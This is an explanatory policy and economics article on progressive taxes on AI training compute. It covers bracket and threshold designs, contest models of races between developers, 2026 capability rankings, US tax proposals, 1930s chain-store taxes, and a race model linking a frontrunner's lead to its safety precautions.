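# Progressive AI taxes that handicap frontrunners, and their effect on close races

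## What a progressive AI tax is and how a race between developers is modelled

A progressive AI tax is a tax on AI development whose average rate rises with the amount taxed. The version that matters most for competition between AI companies taxes the computation developers use to train their models, with the highest rates for those who use the most. A company that trains one of the largest models then pays a bigger share of its costs in tax than a company that trains a mid-sized one, and a university laboratory probably pays nothing.

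A handful of developers are competing to build the most capable AI systems, and the ones ahead tend to use the most computation. A tax rate that rises with the amount of computation used is therefore generally higher for developers nearer the front. The frontrunner (the developer ahead in capability) pays more for its next step than the laggards pay for theirs, and its lead (the margin over the next developer, in capability or in months) may shrink. Whether that is beneficial or dangerous depends on how developers in a race behave. Economists and AI researchers have tried to work this out with small mathematical models, using terms partly from tax design and partly from the theory of contests.

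### Training runs and compute

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that training adjusts as the model processes data. The computation that produces a model is called a training run. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) define training compute as the total number of operations performed over the whole run. Most of these are floating-point operations (FLOP), which are additions and multiplications of numbers with a fractional part. FLOP measures an amount of computation, while FLOP/s measures a chip's speed in operations per second. Heim and Koessler give the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which is rated at 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week. At that speed, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take 50,000 chips between ten and eleven weeks. It would take longer in practice because chips run below their rated speed.

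People also use "compute" for the chips, data centres and electricity that developers pay for. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) collected data on 500 AI supercomputers. The largest in March 2025 was Colossus, which belonged to the developer xAI. It held 200,000 chips, had cost about $7bn in hardware and drew 300 megawatts, as much as 250,000 households. Between 2019 and early 2025, the hardware cost of the leading machines rose 1.9-fold a year while their performance rose 2.5-fold, so a given amount of computing power got about a quarter cheaper every year. Developers more than used up this saving, as the compute behind notable models has grown four- to five-fold a year since 2010. This growth makes it hard to write a tax schedule in FLOP, because a training run that is very large when the law passes may be average two years later.

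Heim and Koessler list properties that make compute useful for regulation, and most of them would also be useful to a tax authority deciding whether to tax compute rather than profit or revenue. A developer can estimate a training run's compute before it starts. An outside party, such as the company that rents out the chips, can check the figure without learning how the model works. Compute is also proportional to the cost of the computing resources, which keeps the burden off small players. But a tax on compute would have the same defects as regulation based on it. Compute is an imperfect guide to what a model can do, and as training methods improve, developers need less of it to reach the same capability.

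Even the size of a training run depends partly on which stages it includes. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the large initial stage in which a model learns from general data, whereas a recital of the European Union's AI Act suggests adding later stages such as fine-tuning. When they wrote, fine-tuning usually took around 1% of pre-training compute, and about 14% in the largest case they knew of, so including it made little difference to the total. In September 2024, after they wrote, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and depend much more on the later stages of training. A tax on pre-training alone would therefore miss more of the training compute now than it would have when they wrote.

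### Brackets and thresholds

A tax's marginal rate is the rate on the next unit taxed, which here is a unit of compute. Its average rate is the total tax divided by the total cost. A tax is progressive if the average rate rises with the amount of compute used, and the simplest way to achieve this is with brackets, as in an income tax.

In an invented example, three developers have training runs of 4, 2 and 0.5 units, where a unit is 10²⁶ FLOP and costs $1bn. The tax rate is 0% on the first unit, 10% on the next two and 40% on the rest.

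| Size of run | Cost before tax | Tax bill | Average rate | Cost of one further unit, with tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 units | $4bn | $0.6bn | 15% | $1.4bn |
| 2 units | $2bn | $0.1bn | 5% | $1.1bn |
| 0.5 units | $0.5bn | nothing | 0% | $1.05bn |

The frontrunner pays nothing on its first unit, $0.2bn on the next two and $0.4bn on the fourth. Its average rate is 15%, which sounds mild. For a race, though, the last column matters more. Before the tax, one more unit cost every developer $1bn. Now it costs the frontrunner $1.4bn and its nearest rival $1.1bn, and it is that difference which bears on the decision to train something bigger. (The smallest developer's next unit takes it from 0.5 to 1.5, half of it free of tax and half at 10%.)

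A laggard that tries to catch up moves into the same tax brackets. To go from two units to four, the middle developer pays $2.5bn instead of the $2bn it would have paid before the tax. A tax based on size therefore handicaps any developer that trains at that size, and today's frontrunner is only the first to do so. The tax can even handicap the followers instead. If the frontrunner finished its four-unit run the year before the tax took effect, it paid $4bn for a run that will cost every follower $4.6bn.

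Under a threshold rule, unlike a bracket, a developer whose run crosses the line owes the higher rate on all of the run's compute, including the part below the line. If the same 10% and 40% rates applied this way, the tax would be $0.3bn on a run of exactly three units and $1.2bn on a run of 3.01 units. The last hundredth of a unit, worth $10m of compute, would add about $0.9bn to the bill. Developers would therefore plan runs either just under the line or well past it. The frontrunner's bill at four units would be $1.6bn, compared with $0.6bn under brackets.

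Existing AI law uses thresholds. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training compute passes 10²⁵ FLOP, and its developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, report serious incidents and secure it against theft. A 2023 US executive order set a reporting threshold at 10²⁶ operations, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Both rules imposed duties rather than charges, but a legislator who wanted a tax quickly could easily reuse one of these thresholds. The tax owed would then jump at that threshold.

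### A race as a contest

In economics, a contest is a model in which rivals put in effort to raise their chance of winning a prize, and the losers do not get their effort back. Examples include patent races and lobbying for a monopoly licence. For AI developers, the prize might be the largest share of a very large market or, in the more dramatic versions, lasting political or military advantage. Effort is mainly compute used to improve capability, and a developer that spends $4bn training a model has spent that money even if it comes second.

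The model needs a rule that turns effort into a chance of winning. A common one gives each contestant a chance equal to its share of total effort, the sum of what all of them put in. With efforts of 4, 2 and 0.5, the frontrunner wins with a probability of about 62%, the middle developer 31% and the smallest 8%. A more general rule first raises each effort to a power r:

chance of developer 1 = x₁ʳ / (x₁ʳ + x₂ʳ + x₃ʳ)

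Here x is effort and r measures decisiveness, which is how strongly a small advantage raises the chance of winning. At r = 1, each developer's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. At r = 2, the same three efforts give chances of 79%, 20% and 1%. As r grows without limit, the chance that the developer with the most effort wins approaches 100%, however small its lead.

Nobody knows how decisive the real race is, and this may change over time. If all customers move to the best model within a week of its release, a developer with a slightly better model wins nearly the whole market. It gains little if customers stay where they are out of habit or because the second-best model is cheaper. It is also unclear whether a developer that arrives three months early gains only three months of extra revenue or wins the race outright.

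A handicap is a rule that makes winning harder for the stronger contestant, either by discounting its score or by raising its cost. A progressive tax raises its cost. If every developer kept its budget fixed, which is an artificial assumption, the frontrunner's $4bn would have to cover the tax and would buy 3.57 units of effort instead of 4. The middle developer's $2bn would buy 1.91 instead of 2, and the smallest developer would lose nothing. Under the plain-shares rule, the frontrunner's chance of winning would fall from 62% to 60%. This movement of the contestants' chances towards equality is called levelling, and it is small at these tax rates. Total effort would fall from 6.5 units to just under 6.

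However, budgets can change in response to the tax, and most of the argument over it is about how they change. The frontrunner may decide that a unit is not worth $1.4bn and cut back by more than a fixed budget would require. Its rival, seeing a better chance of winning, may raise and spend more money, and the frontrunner may respond by spending more too. Total effort can rise or fall as a result, and contest theorists have formal results on when each happens.

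Modelling the race as a single contest with one prize and one finish is a large simplification. Developers release models every few months, earn money from each, and start each round from where the last one left them, so a lead in one round helps fund the next. The one-shot model leaves out much of a long commercial rivalry, but it may still be right for people who expect a decisive moment, such as the first system that can do AI research unaided.

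### Safety, speed and who pays for a catastrophe

Race models that deal with danger also assume a safety–speed tradeoff, in which the time or resources a developer spends on safety slow it down. For example, a company that tests an AI model for two more months releases it two months later, and researchers who look for hidden faults in the current model can't spend that time building the next one.

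The assumed tradeoff does not hold for all safety work. Some of this work improves the product, since customers will pay for a model that reliably follows instructions, and developers will do it without prompting. The tradeoff applies to the rest, such as long evaluations that end with a decision to delay, or security rules that slow a laboratory's own staff.

Left alone, a private developer will do too little of this, because it bears only part of a catastrophe's cost. Its owners can lose no more than the company is worth. OpenAI was valued at $1.25 trillion in its last private funding round, according to *AI*, a newsletter comparison of the two leading American developers (Parekh, 2026). If an AI accident would do $10 trillion of damage, and one month of extra testing lowers its probability by one in a thousand, that month is worth $10bn to the world on average but at most $1.25bn to OpenAI's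 owners. If the delay costs the company $3bn in lost business, the owners would rather release now, though the world as a whole would be $7bn better off if they waited. Courts can't close this gap, because nobody can collect more from a company than it has. The people who run the company live in the same world and may care about it for reasons the share price doesn't reflect, so the real shortfall is somewhat smaller than this calculation suggests, but still large.

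Competition adds to the pressure to release early. A developer that delays release by a month may lose the race as well as a month's sales, and if a rival is about to release something equally dangerous, the delay improves safety less than it would if there were no rival. The models disagree about how this pressure changes with the distance between the developers.

### How close the race was in late 2026

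By public measures, the leading developers were very close, and had been for more than two years. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines more than 50 tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 ranked first for 352 days after its release in March 2023, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. From then until June 2026, 17 models held first place, starting with Claude 3 Opus, for a median of about seven weeks. The longest stay was 98 days, by OpenAI's o1.

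Those figures make the race look a little closer than it was. Epoch AI counted models rather than companies, so o1 replacing o1-mini was a change at the top even though both were OpenAI's. It also counted any increase in score, even one inside the margin of error, and it notes that several stays at the top would be moderately longer if only statistically clear changes counted. At the June 2026 cut-off, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro stood at 161.3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 161.0, each with an uncertainty range more than ten points wide. Epoch AI found that the top score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so the gap of 0.3 points is about a week's progress on that trend.

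Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, are further back. Epoch AI reported in May that the best of them had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points, since January 2026. Converting points into months is imprecise, since at 14 points a year, 8 points would be nearly seven months. The list of studies in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* has no newer overall figure, but it includes an October 2026 result showing a lag of six to seven months in cyber capabilities, and an October 2025 estimate of about three months overall. Open-weight models may have fallen slightly further behind, but they are still fairly close to the best closed models.

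Launches were especially close together in November 2026, when Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagship models between the 9th and the 18th, according to TecAdmin's roundup *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). On the 10th, *Google prend la tête, un seul classement ne suffit plus* (Souissi, 2026) reported that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 by 60 to 59 on a rival index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 then passed Gemini with 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. In mid-November, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 second.

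Anyone designing a tax on the frontrunner would first have to choose a ranking, because the rankings disagreed about who led. Anthropic was first on the Artificial Analysis index. On Epoch AI's index, as Parekh read it on 26 November, the best public models of Anthropic and OpenAI were tied at about 174. Arena, a website where users compare anonymous answers and vote for the better one, had Google first in the week to 22 November, Meta fourth, and no OpenAI model in the top ten. According to IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese weekly summary of the Arena results, the votes measure taste and not ability. Arena's top ten models were within 26 points of one another. If its points work like chess ratings, users would prefer the first model to the tenth only about 54% of the time.

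All of these rankings cover released models. Parekh also reproduces an OpenAI chart in which an unreleased internal model predicts text better than GPT-6.2. OpenAI uses this measure to assess its underlying models, but each developer calculates it on its own data, so outsiders cannot compare OpenAI's figure with Anthropic's. If unreleased models are counted, the lead could be wider than the public scores suggest, or another company could hold it.

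The most capable model is also not always the one trained with the most compute. Epoch AI's speculative estimates are 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, and 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-5, released a month later. GPT-5 took first place on the index with a score of 150, while Grok 4 scored 147 and never led. Under the invented schedule above, xAI would have owed $1bn and OpenAI nothing. By April 2026 the Chinese developer DeepSeek had come within a fraction of a point of GPT-5's score with about a seventh of GPT-5's estimated compute. Epoch AI's table has no compute figures for the leading closed models of 2026. If the estimates for 2025 are even roughly right, a tax on the largest training run can fall on a company behind the frontrunner and leave the frontrunner untaxed.

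### The positions in dispute

There are three competing views on how to treat the leading developers. The first is to tax the largest developers more, on the grounds that they can best afford it and that a few companies should not hold so much power. The second is to protect the frontrunner's lead, because a developer that is months ahead can stop to check its work, and a tax that narrows the lead takes that time away. The third is to tax leading itself, so that being ahead is less rewarding and every developer, including the frontrunner, has less reason to hurry.

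## The case for taxing the largest developers more heavily

Politicians who want to tax the largest AI companies are mostly concerned about layoffs, electricity bills and a few very large fortunes, and they say little about the race between developers. Their arguments would also apply to a graduated tax on training runs. Some of these arguments support a higher rate on larger runs, while others support only taxing AI companies on the same terms as everyone else.

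### Ability to pay

In *Why We Need to Tax AI*, Massachusetts senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) proposed an excise tax on the energy that data centres use and wrote that it should "focus on the companies that can afford it". Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic and would be among those paying, agrees with the principle. He wrote in January 2026 that the inequality he expects from AI would "justify a more robust tax policy on basic moral grounds", according to Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026). He added that billionaires will get a bad version of the policy if they don't support a good one.

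The largest developers should pay a higher rate for the same reason as people with high incomes, which is that the more money people have, the less the last dollar matters to them. Companies don't feel hardship, though, and the burden of the tax ends up with their owners, staff or customers. A graduated rate makes the owners more likely to bear it. Under a flat tax, every developer's costs rise in proportion, and all of them can raise their prices. A frontrunner that pays a higher rate than its rivals can't raise its prices as much without losing customers to them.

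Ability to pay usually means income, which is a problem for this argument. In *34 Ways to Tax AI*, a Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator paper, Ramzanali (2026) points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI make no profit and therefore pay no federal corporate income tax. In *Tax AI to Create Jobs*, Casar (2026), a Texas congressman who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, treats this as a reason to tax AI directly. He wants a tax that raises money even if employers lay people off before the AI companies are profitable.

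The argument from ability to pay is stronger for taxing Google or Meta, which can pay out of current profits, than for taxing a loss-making frontrunner. A company that investors value at over a trillion dollars can certainly find $600m, the frontrunner's bill in the invented schedule, but if it has no profits it must raise the money from investors, who will provide it only while they expect the company to stay near the front. A tax on profits would follow ability to pay more closely, and RAND's *Tax Policy Options to Promote Employment and Mitigate Federal Revenue Impacts* (2026) includes a progressive profits tax among its options.

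### Tax advantages that large builders already have

Ramzanali also argues that the tax code has helped pay for the AI boom. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia received $75bn in federal tax breaks in 2025 and were among the six listed American companies that received the most. The statutory tax rate is 21%, but he cites effective rates of 1.4% for Amazon, 2.4% for Microsoft, 3.6% for Meta and 7.9% for Alphabet.

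One of these advantages is bonus depreciation, which lets a company deduct the full cost of equipment in the year it buys it. *How Federal Tax Policy Can Address AI* (Wamhoff, Hughes and Frankel, 2026) compares a business that buys a $500,000 machine with one that pays a worker $500,000 over ten years. The first can deduct the full amount immediately, even if it borrowed the money and repays it over a decade, while the second has to deduct the wages year by year. Casar adds that employers pay payroll tax on wages but no equivalent tax on AI.

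The deduction is worth less than its headline size. A profitable company that spends $4bn on chips cuts its federal tax by $840m in the first year. If it had to spread the deduction evenly over five years, it would save the same $840m in instalments of $168m. At an interest rate of 8%, getting the money early is worth about $116m, or 3% of the price of the chips. So part of the $75bn is probably tax that the companies have only postponed. Tax Foundation's *Should We Tax Artificial Intelligence?* argues that most of the concern about these deductions comes from misunderstanding them.

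The deduction goes first to profitable companies that own data centres, because a company without taxable profits can't use it straight away. A developer that rents its chips benefits only if their owner passes on some of the saving. Ending the deduction would cost Google directly, since it trains on its own chips, and would affect OpenAI and Anthropic mostly through higher rental prices.

States and cities add their own incentives. According to AI Now Institute's *Repeal Tax Subsidies Given to AI Firms and Data Center Speculators*, they exempt data centres from sales taxes at the expense of schools and other local services. Some Republicans object too. A bill by Senator Bernie Moreno of Ohio would tax state and local incentives for large AI data centres at 100%, according to the Tax Foundation, so companies would gain nothing by accepting them.

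All of this supports ending the subsidies, but it doesn't show that a run of four units should face a higher rate than a run of two, because without the subsidies the large builder is on the same terms as everyone else. The way the subsidies end could also favour the frontrunner. The Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026), written for Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon, would remove bonus depreciation and two other breaks for new data centres only. A frontrunner would keep the deductions on what it has already built, while a challenger that starts building next year would get none.

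### Economic and political power

Ramzanali writes that governments have long used taxes to check concentrations of economic and political power. Part of the concern about AI is ordinary market power. Equitable Growth's *Tackling AI, taxation, and the fair distribution of AI's benefits* attributes the political influence of the largest technology companies to their control of data and computing resources. Casar says that AI companies are already spending hundreds of millions of dollars on elections to shape the rules that will govern them.

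This argument is strongest if the winner of the race would gain a lasting advantage over every rival. That company might become too powerful for a legislature to tax, so people who expect this outcome have a reason to act while several developers are still close together. The concern is weaker if AI becomes an ordinary technology market with three or four strong competitors.

A moderate tax would do little about either kind of power. Under the invented schedule, with fixed budgets, the frontrunner's chance of winning fell only from 62% to 60%. People who care most about power have therefore turned to public ownership. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont has introduced a bill that would take 50% of the stock of the biggest AI companies as a one-time tax and put it in a public fund. Wamhoff and colleagues report estimates that the fund would start at about $7 trillion and pay every American around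 $1,000 in the first year, but add that its supporters may value a say in the companies' decisions more than the money. LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left* sets out the legal basis, which includes a 1929 Supreme Court decision that let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells.

Taxing a handful of companies can also increase their power. *Vláda velkých korporátů. Zdanění AI může pomoci stvořit novou aristokracii*, a Czech opinion column in e15, warns that a state which pays its pensions from the taxes of a few AI companies can no longer dictate terms to them. This is a problem for any plan that ties public spending to AI revenue, including Casar's jobs programme. If the tax is also meant to shrink the largest training runs, its two aims conflict, because revenue falls as the runs shrink and a government that needs the money will be reluctant to let that happen.

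### Keeping entry open

The same column accuses technology billionaires of asking for AI taxes because they would work as a licence that start-ups can't afford. It cites the economist George Stigler, who argued that regulation often helps the companies it was meant to restrain. The accusation is reasonable if the tax is a fixed fee. A $100m licence fee would add 2.5% to the cost of a $4bn training run and 20% to the cost of a $500m one.

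Under a graduated tax with an exemption at the bottom, small developers pay nothing and the largest pay the most. This is probably the best reason for opponents of concentration to prefer a tax to other kinds of AI regulation, where legal and paperwork costs aren't much lower for small companies. Several American proposals include such an exemption. Wyden's staff would exempt small local data-centre operators unless they sell services to one of the giant cloud companies. Sanders would tax only companies whose gross receipts from AI exceed $200m a year, according to Thomson Reuters' *Sanders calls for tax on systemically important AI activity payable in equity*.

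An exemption for small developers protects only those that stay small. A start-up that catches up with the frontrunner in size owes the same top rate while its revenue is still low. The tax would leave plenty of room for companies that build specialised or cheaper models, but it would do less for the few that might replace the leader, unless they could match the leader's models with much less compute.

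### Harm that rises faster than size

Another argument for taxing larger runs at higher rates would apply even if every developer were equally rich. A Pigouvian tax charges a company for the costs it imposes on other people, so that it takes them into account. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, count systemic risks from rapid frontier development among the costs that AI can shift onto others, along with pressure on the local environment and the displacement of workers. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) mentions the FLOP each company uses as one possible base for such a tax.

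Let x be the size of a training run, and suppose that its expected harm to other people is kx², where k is a constant. Making the run slightly larger adds harm at the rate given by the slope of that curve:

marginal damage = 2kx

Suppose a training run of x units costs its developer c per unit and causes expected harm of kx². Without a tax, the developer will enlarge the run until the last unit is worth only c. That unit costs society c + 2kx, so the run is larger than is best for society. A tax of 2kx on the last unit makes the developer's cost equal to society's. The right rate per unit therefore rises with the size of the run, and the tax on the whole run adds up to the expected harm, kx².

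If a unit is again 10²⁶ FLOP and costs $1bn, and k is $50m, the three developers from the earlier example would face these charges:

| Size of run | Expected harm, and tax bill | Average rate | Tax rate on the last unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 units | $800m | 20% | 40% |
| 2 units | $200m | 10% | 20% |
| 0.5 units | $12.5m | 2.5% | 5% |

Under the formula, a run that uses four units of compute does four times as much harm as a run that uses two. Two separate two-unit runs would together do half as much harm as the single four-unit run. If the formula is right, a developer that splits its compute between smaller models to save tax also reduces harm, which is the purpose of the tax.

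The case depends on the exponent in kx². If harm is proportional to size, marginal damage is constant and the right tax is flat. If harm rises more slowly than size, the rate should fall as runs get larger. Capability tends to improve by a similar step each time compute doubles, so under kx² each step quadruples the expected harm. That may be true near a dangerous ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended networks, where slightly weaker models do almost no damage, but nobody has measured it. Lawmakers assumed something similar when they chose training compute as their proxy for risk, as *Position* (2026) notes of the EU's AI Act and the revoked US executive order. *Position* argues for taxing tokens, the units of text that models process, but concedes that a tax on FLOP may be easier to audit.

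The constant k also changes over time. Better training methods raise k by making a run of a given size more capable, while better defences lower it. If most of the danger comes from abilities the world has never faced, the first developer to reach a given size does more harm than the fifth, and a tax based on size alone overcharges those that follow.

A more serious objection is that harm depends on care as well as size. Suppose expected harm is kx²/s, where s measures care, so doubling s halves the harm. A frontrunner that trains four units at s = 2 does $400m of expected harm, and a rival that trains three units at s = 1 does $450m. Under the size-based tax, the frontrunner pays $800m and the rival pays $450m. The rival pays less even though its run is more dangerous, and the frontrunner's care does not lower its tax.

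The tax authority could give a discount for care, but it can check a compute bill far more easily than the quality of a developer's testing, and developers would concentrate on whatever earned the discount. Without a discount, the schedule has to reflect how careful developers of each size typically are. If care grows in proportion to the size of a run, harm is only proportional to size, and the case for a rising rate disappears. If the tax also made the frontrunner less careful by narrowing its lead, it could increase expected harm even while reducing the size of the run.

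### What lawmakers proposed in 2026

None of the main American proposals taxes training runs at rates that rise with their size, and only one of them is clearly progressive.

| Proposal | What it taxes | Does the rate rise with size? | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warren, May | Energy that data centres use | Unclear, as she gave no rates | Health care, education and support for workers |
| Casar, August | Token value or AI revenue of large AI companies | No, it rises with unemployment | A jobs programme and fewer layoffs |
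| Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff, August | Gross receipts of data-centre operators | No, one low single-digit rate with exemptions | Help for affected workers and communities |
| Sanders, June | Stock of AI companies with over $200m in AI receipts | No, 50% above the threshold | Public ownership and dividends |
| Schatz, March (draft) | Revenue of AI companies | Yes, but the rates are not public | Jobs for displaced workers |

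Warren says of her tax, "the bigger the data center, the more they pay". That could describe a flat tax as well as a progressive one, since a data centre ten times larger also pays ten times as much under a flat charge per kilowatt-hour. Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* describes a flat version, a House bill by Representative Andrea Salinas of Oregon that would charge data centres above one megawatt one cent per kilowatt-hour. xAI's 300-megawatt Colossus would owe about $26m for a year at full power, which would hardly affect anyone's decision to build when the hardware alone costs $7bn.

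In his May article, Casar proposed basing the tax on the computing power that companies use to train and run models as well as on their tokens, with a higher rate on AI used by big corporations. His August bill no longer taxes training compute. It taxes the value of the tokens a company sells or its revenue from AI products, whichever is higher, according to the Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026). PolicyRisk, which summarises legislation, lists starting rates of 2% on tokens and 3% on transactions, which rise once a broad measure of unemployment passes 5%.

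The proposal from Wyden's staff would tax training runs indirectly. A company that trains a model in its own data centre has no sales to tax, so operators with more than $25bn of data-centre assets would be taxed on at least their costs plus a profit margin. The same rule would apply to data centres that mainly serve a customer spending at least $2bn a year on such services. Most frontrunners would be covered, but at the same low rate as everyone else. If that rate were 3%, the tax on a $4bn training run would be somewhat more than $120m.

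Sanders's bill uses training compute most directly, to help determine which companies count as AI businesses. Developing or selling a model qualifies if the model's training compute exceeded a threshold, which the commerce secretary would adjust every year to keep up with the technology. The tax is still a single rate on stock, so a company already over the threshold would not owe more for using more compute. *AI Tax Coming?* (Kumaresan, 2026), relying on an Axios report, says the office of Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii called its draft a "progressive non-deductible excise tax".

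Ramzanali's 34 options, published in October, cover data centres, chips, data, AI companies, automation and general tax reform. They do not include a tax on training runs, and the closest options are taxes on data-centre electricity, cloud computing and computer equipment. He does not recommend any option over the others. His aims include checking power and discouraging speculative investment, but he does not mention the gap between developers. Elena Patel and Aparna Mathur reviewed the proposals the same month in Brookings' *Taxing artificial intelligence* (2026). In August, Patel and Tracy Gordon had complained in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* that the debate moved on to "which tax?" before lawmakers had settled what they wanted a tax to achieve.

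When these politicians mention a race, they mean the one between the United States and China. Warren says America would stay competitive under her tax, and Wyden's staff say his would not endanger American leadership. Senator Mike Rounds of South Dakota, a Republican, told Roll Call that taxing AI would slow it down and send it elsewhere. Only Casar welcomes some delay, calling slower adoption by employers "a feature as much as a bug" because it gives workers time to adapt. No sponsor has said the tax should narrow or widen the gap between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

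No government appears to have enacted a graduated tax on training runs. In May, Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* found that many governments were interested in taxing AI but few could define what they would tax. Two months later, National Law Review's *Will Businesses be Taxed for Using AI?* still described the FLOP tax as an idea from policy research. The American bills may get further in 2027, since the Democrats won back both houses of Congress in November, but President Trump could veto them.

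### The chain-store taxes of the 1930s

The closest precedent comes from American retailing. Chains such as the grocer A&P spread quickly in the 1920s. Independent shopkeepers complained that the chains bought more cheaply, sent local money to distant owners and would soon control the market. Before the Second World War, more than half of the states responded by passing taxes that rose with the size of the chain.

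Indiana's 1929 chain-store tax worked like income-tax brackets. A business paid $3 a year for its first store, $10 for each of the next four, $15 for each of the next five, $20 for each of the next ten and $25 for every store after that. Lafayette Jackson, who owned 225 grocery shops in Indianapolis, owed $5,443, or about $24 a shop, and sued. In 1931 the Supreme Court upheld the tax by five votes to four, ruling that chains differed enough from single shops for a state to treat them as a separate class.

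The Court was less tolerant when Kentucky taxed sales instead of stores. Kentucky charged retailers 0.05% on their first $400,000 of annual sales, with the rate rising in steps to 1% on sales above $1m, and the Court struck the tax down in *Stewart Dry Goods v. Lewis* (1935). Justice Owen Roberts wrote for the majority that a sale by a large shop is the same transaction as a sale by a small one, and that larger sales do not reliably bring larger profits. Justice Benjamin Cardozo and two colleagues dissented, arguing that a legislature could reasonably believe that ability to pay generally rises with sales. A tax on compute relies on the same belief, though the losses of the frontrunners in 2026 support Roberts's point about profits.

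Two years later, in *Great A&P v. Grosjean* (1937), Roberts wrote the opinion that upheld the harshest of these schedules. Louisiana charged chains $10 a store if they had no more than ten stores, rising to $550 a store if they had more than 500. The rate depended on how many stores a chain had nationwide and applied to all its stores in Louisiana, as under a threshold rule. A&P had about 15,000 stores, of which 106 were in Louisiana, and it owed $58,300. It paid $5,500 for every ten Louisiana stores, while a purely local chain of ten paid $100. The Court accepted that a Louisiana branch of a national chain competes with the strength of the whole organisation, so the state could take that strength into account. By the same logic, a government could set a developer's rate according to its total compute, wherever the chips are.

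American courts have since become much more deferential to economic legislation, so *Stewart* would probably not stop a graduated tax now. The EU's Court of Justice took Cardozo's view in 2020, when it upheld steeply progressive Hungarian turnover taxes that fell mainly on foreign-owned companies. It called turnover a relevant indicator of ability to pay.

Some supporters of the chain-store taxes openly wanted to limit size. In a 1933 dissent, Justice Louis Brandeis argued that a state's citizens could tax giant corporations to hold them back if they believed that such concentration threatened equality of opportunity. Representative Wright Patman of Texas went furthest, with a 1938 federal bill that would have charged the largest chains up to $1,000 a store, multiplied by the number of states in which they operated. A&P would have owed more than $400m a year, many times its profit. Congress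 never passed the bill, and California's voters rejected a state chain-store tax in 1936 after the legislature had approved it.

The chain-store taxes that took effect don't seem to have reduced concentration much. According to census figures, chains made about a fifth of American retail sales in 1929, about a quarter in 1933 and a little over a fifth in 1939. The taxes may have caused the fall after 1933, but chains were strongest in groceries, which lost share as families recovered from the Depression and began to buy cars and furniture again. Most of the rates were also low. A typical A&P store sold roughly $60,000 of goods a year, so Indiana's top rate of $25 per store was negligible. Louisiana's top rate of $550 was just under 1% of sales, a serious burden for a business that kept about 2% as profit.

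Companies also restructured in response to the taxes. Oil companies leased their filling stations to the people who ran them, making each station an independent business. A&P replaced thousands of small shops with fewer, larger supermarkets, going from more than 15,000 stores in the early 1930s to about 6,000 in the early 1940s while its total sales grew. Supermarkets were cheaper to run anyway, and the taxes gave A&P another reason to build them. It remained the country's largest grocer until the 1970s, when it was overtaken by competitors that had built big suburban supermarkets sooner.

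## The case that a closer race is a less safe one

The chain-store taxes could at worst raise grocery prices, but critics argue that a handicap on the leading AI developer might cause a disaster. In their view, a progressive tax narrows the frontrunner's lead, so a pause or a long round of tests is more likely to let a rival overtake it. The frontrunner therefore takes fewer precautions, and the rival may do the same because it now has a chance of winning.

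Under the invented tax schedule, with fixed budgets, the frontrunner's compute fell from twice the middle developer's to 1.87 times. The lead would shrink by about a tenth if each doubling of compute added the same amount of capability and compute were the only source of the lead. Real developers would change their budgets, and a tax on size can miss the frontrunner altogether, as the estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-5 suggested. Whether a smaller lead makes the race less safe depends on how developers respond to it, and the evidence on that comes mostly from formal models.

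### How a rival's threat limits the leader's safety

Many of these models build on one that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman set out in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is

score = c − s

and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity, meaning how much the team dislikes a rival's safe win. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

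Capability and safety are both measured here in units of the head start a team gains by dropping every precaution. If full precautions take a year, a lead of 0.2 is about ten weeks.

Suppose that every team knows every other team's capability, and that the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. To overtake a leader with safety level s, the second team has to choose a safety level just below s − Δ, which gives it an expected payoff of about s − Δ. If it stays behind, the leader's AI works with probability s, which is worth (1 − e)s to the second team. Overtaking therefore pays when

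s − Δ > (1 − e)s, or s > Δ/e

The leader can do the same calculation. It sets its safety level at Δ/e, the highest level at which the second team has nothing to gain from undercutting it, or at 1 if Δ/e is larger than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula. With enmity at 0.8, it produces these results:

| Lead | Leader's safety level | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or more | 1 | 0% |
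| 0.6 | 0.75 | 25% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 75% |

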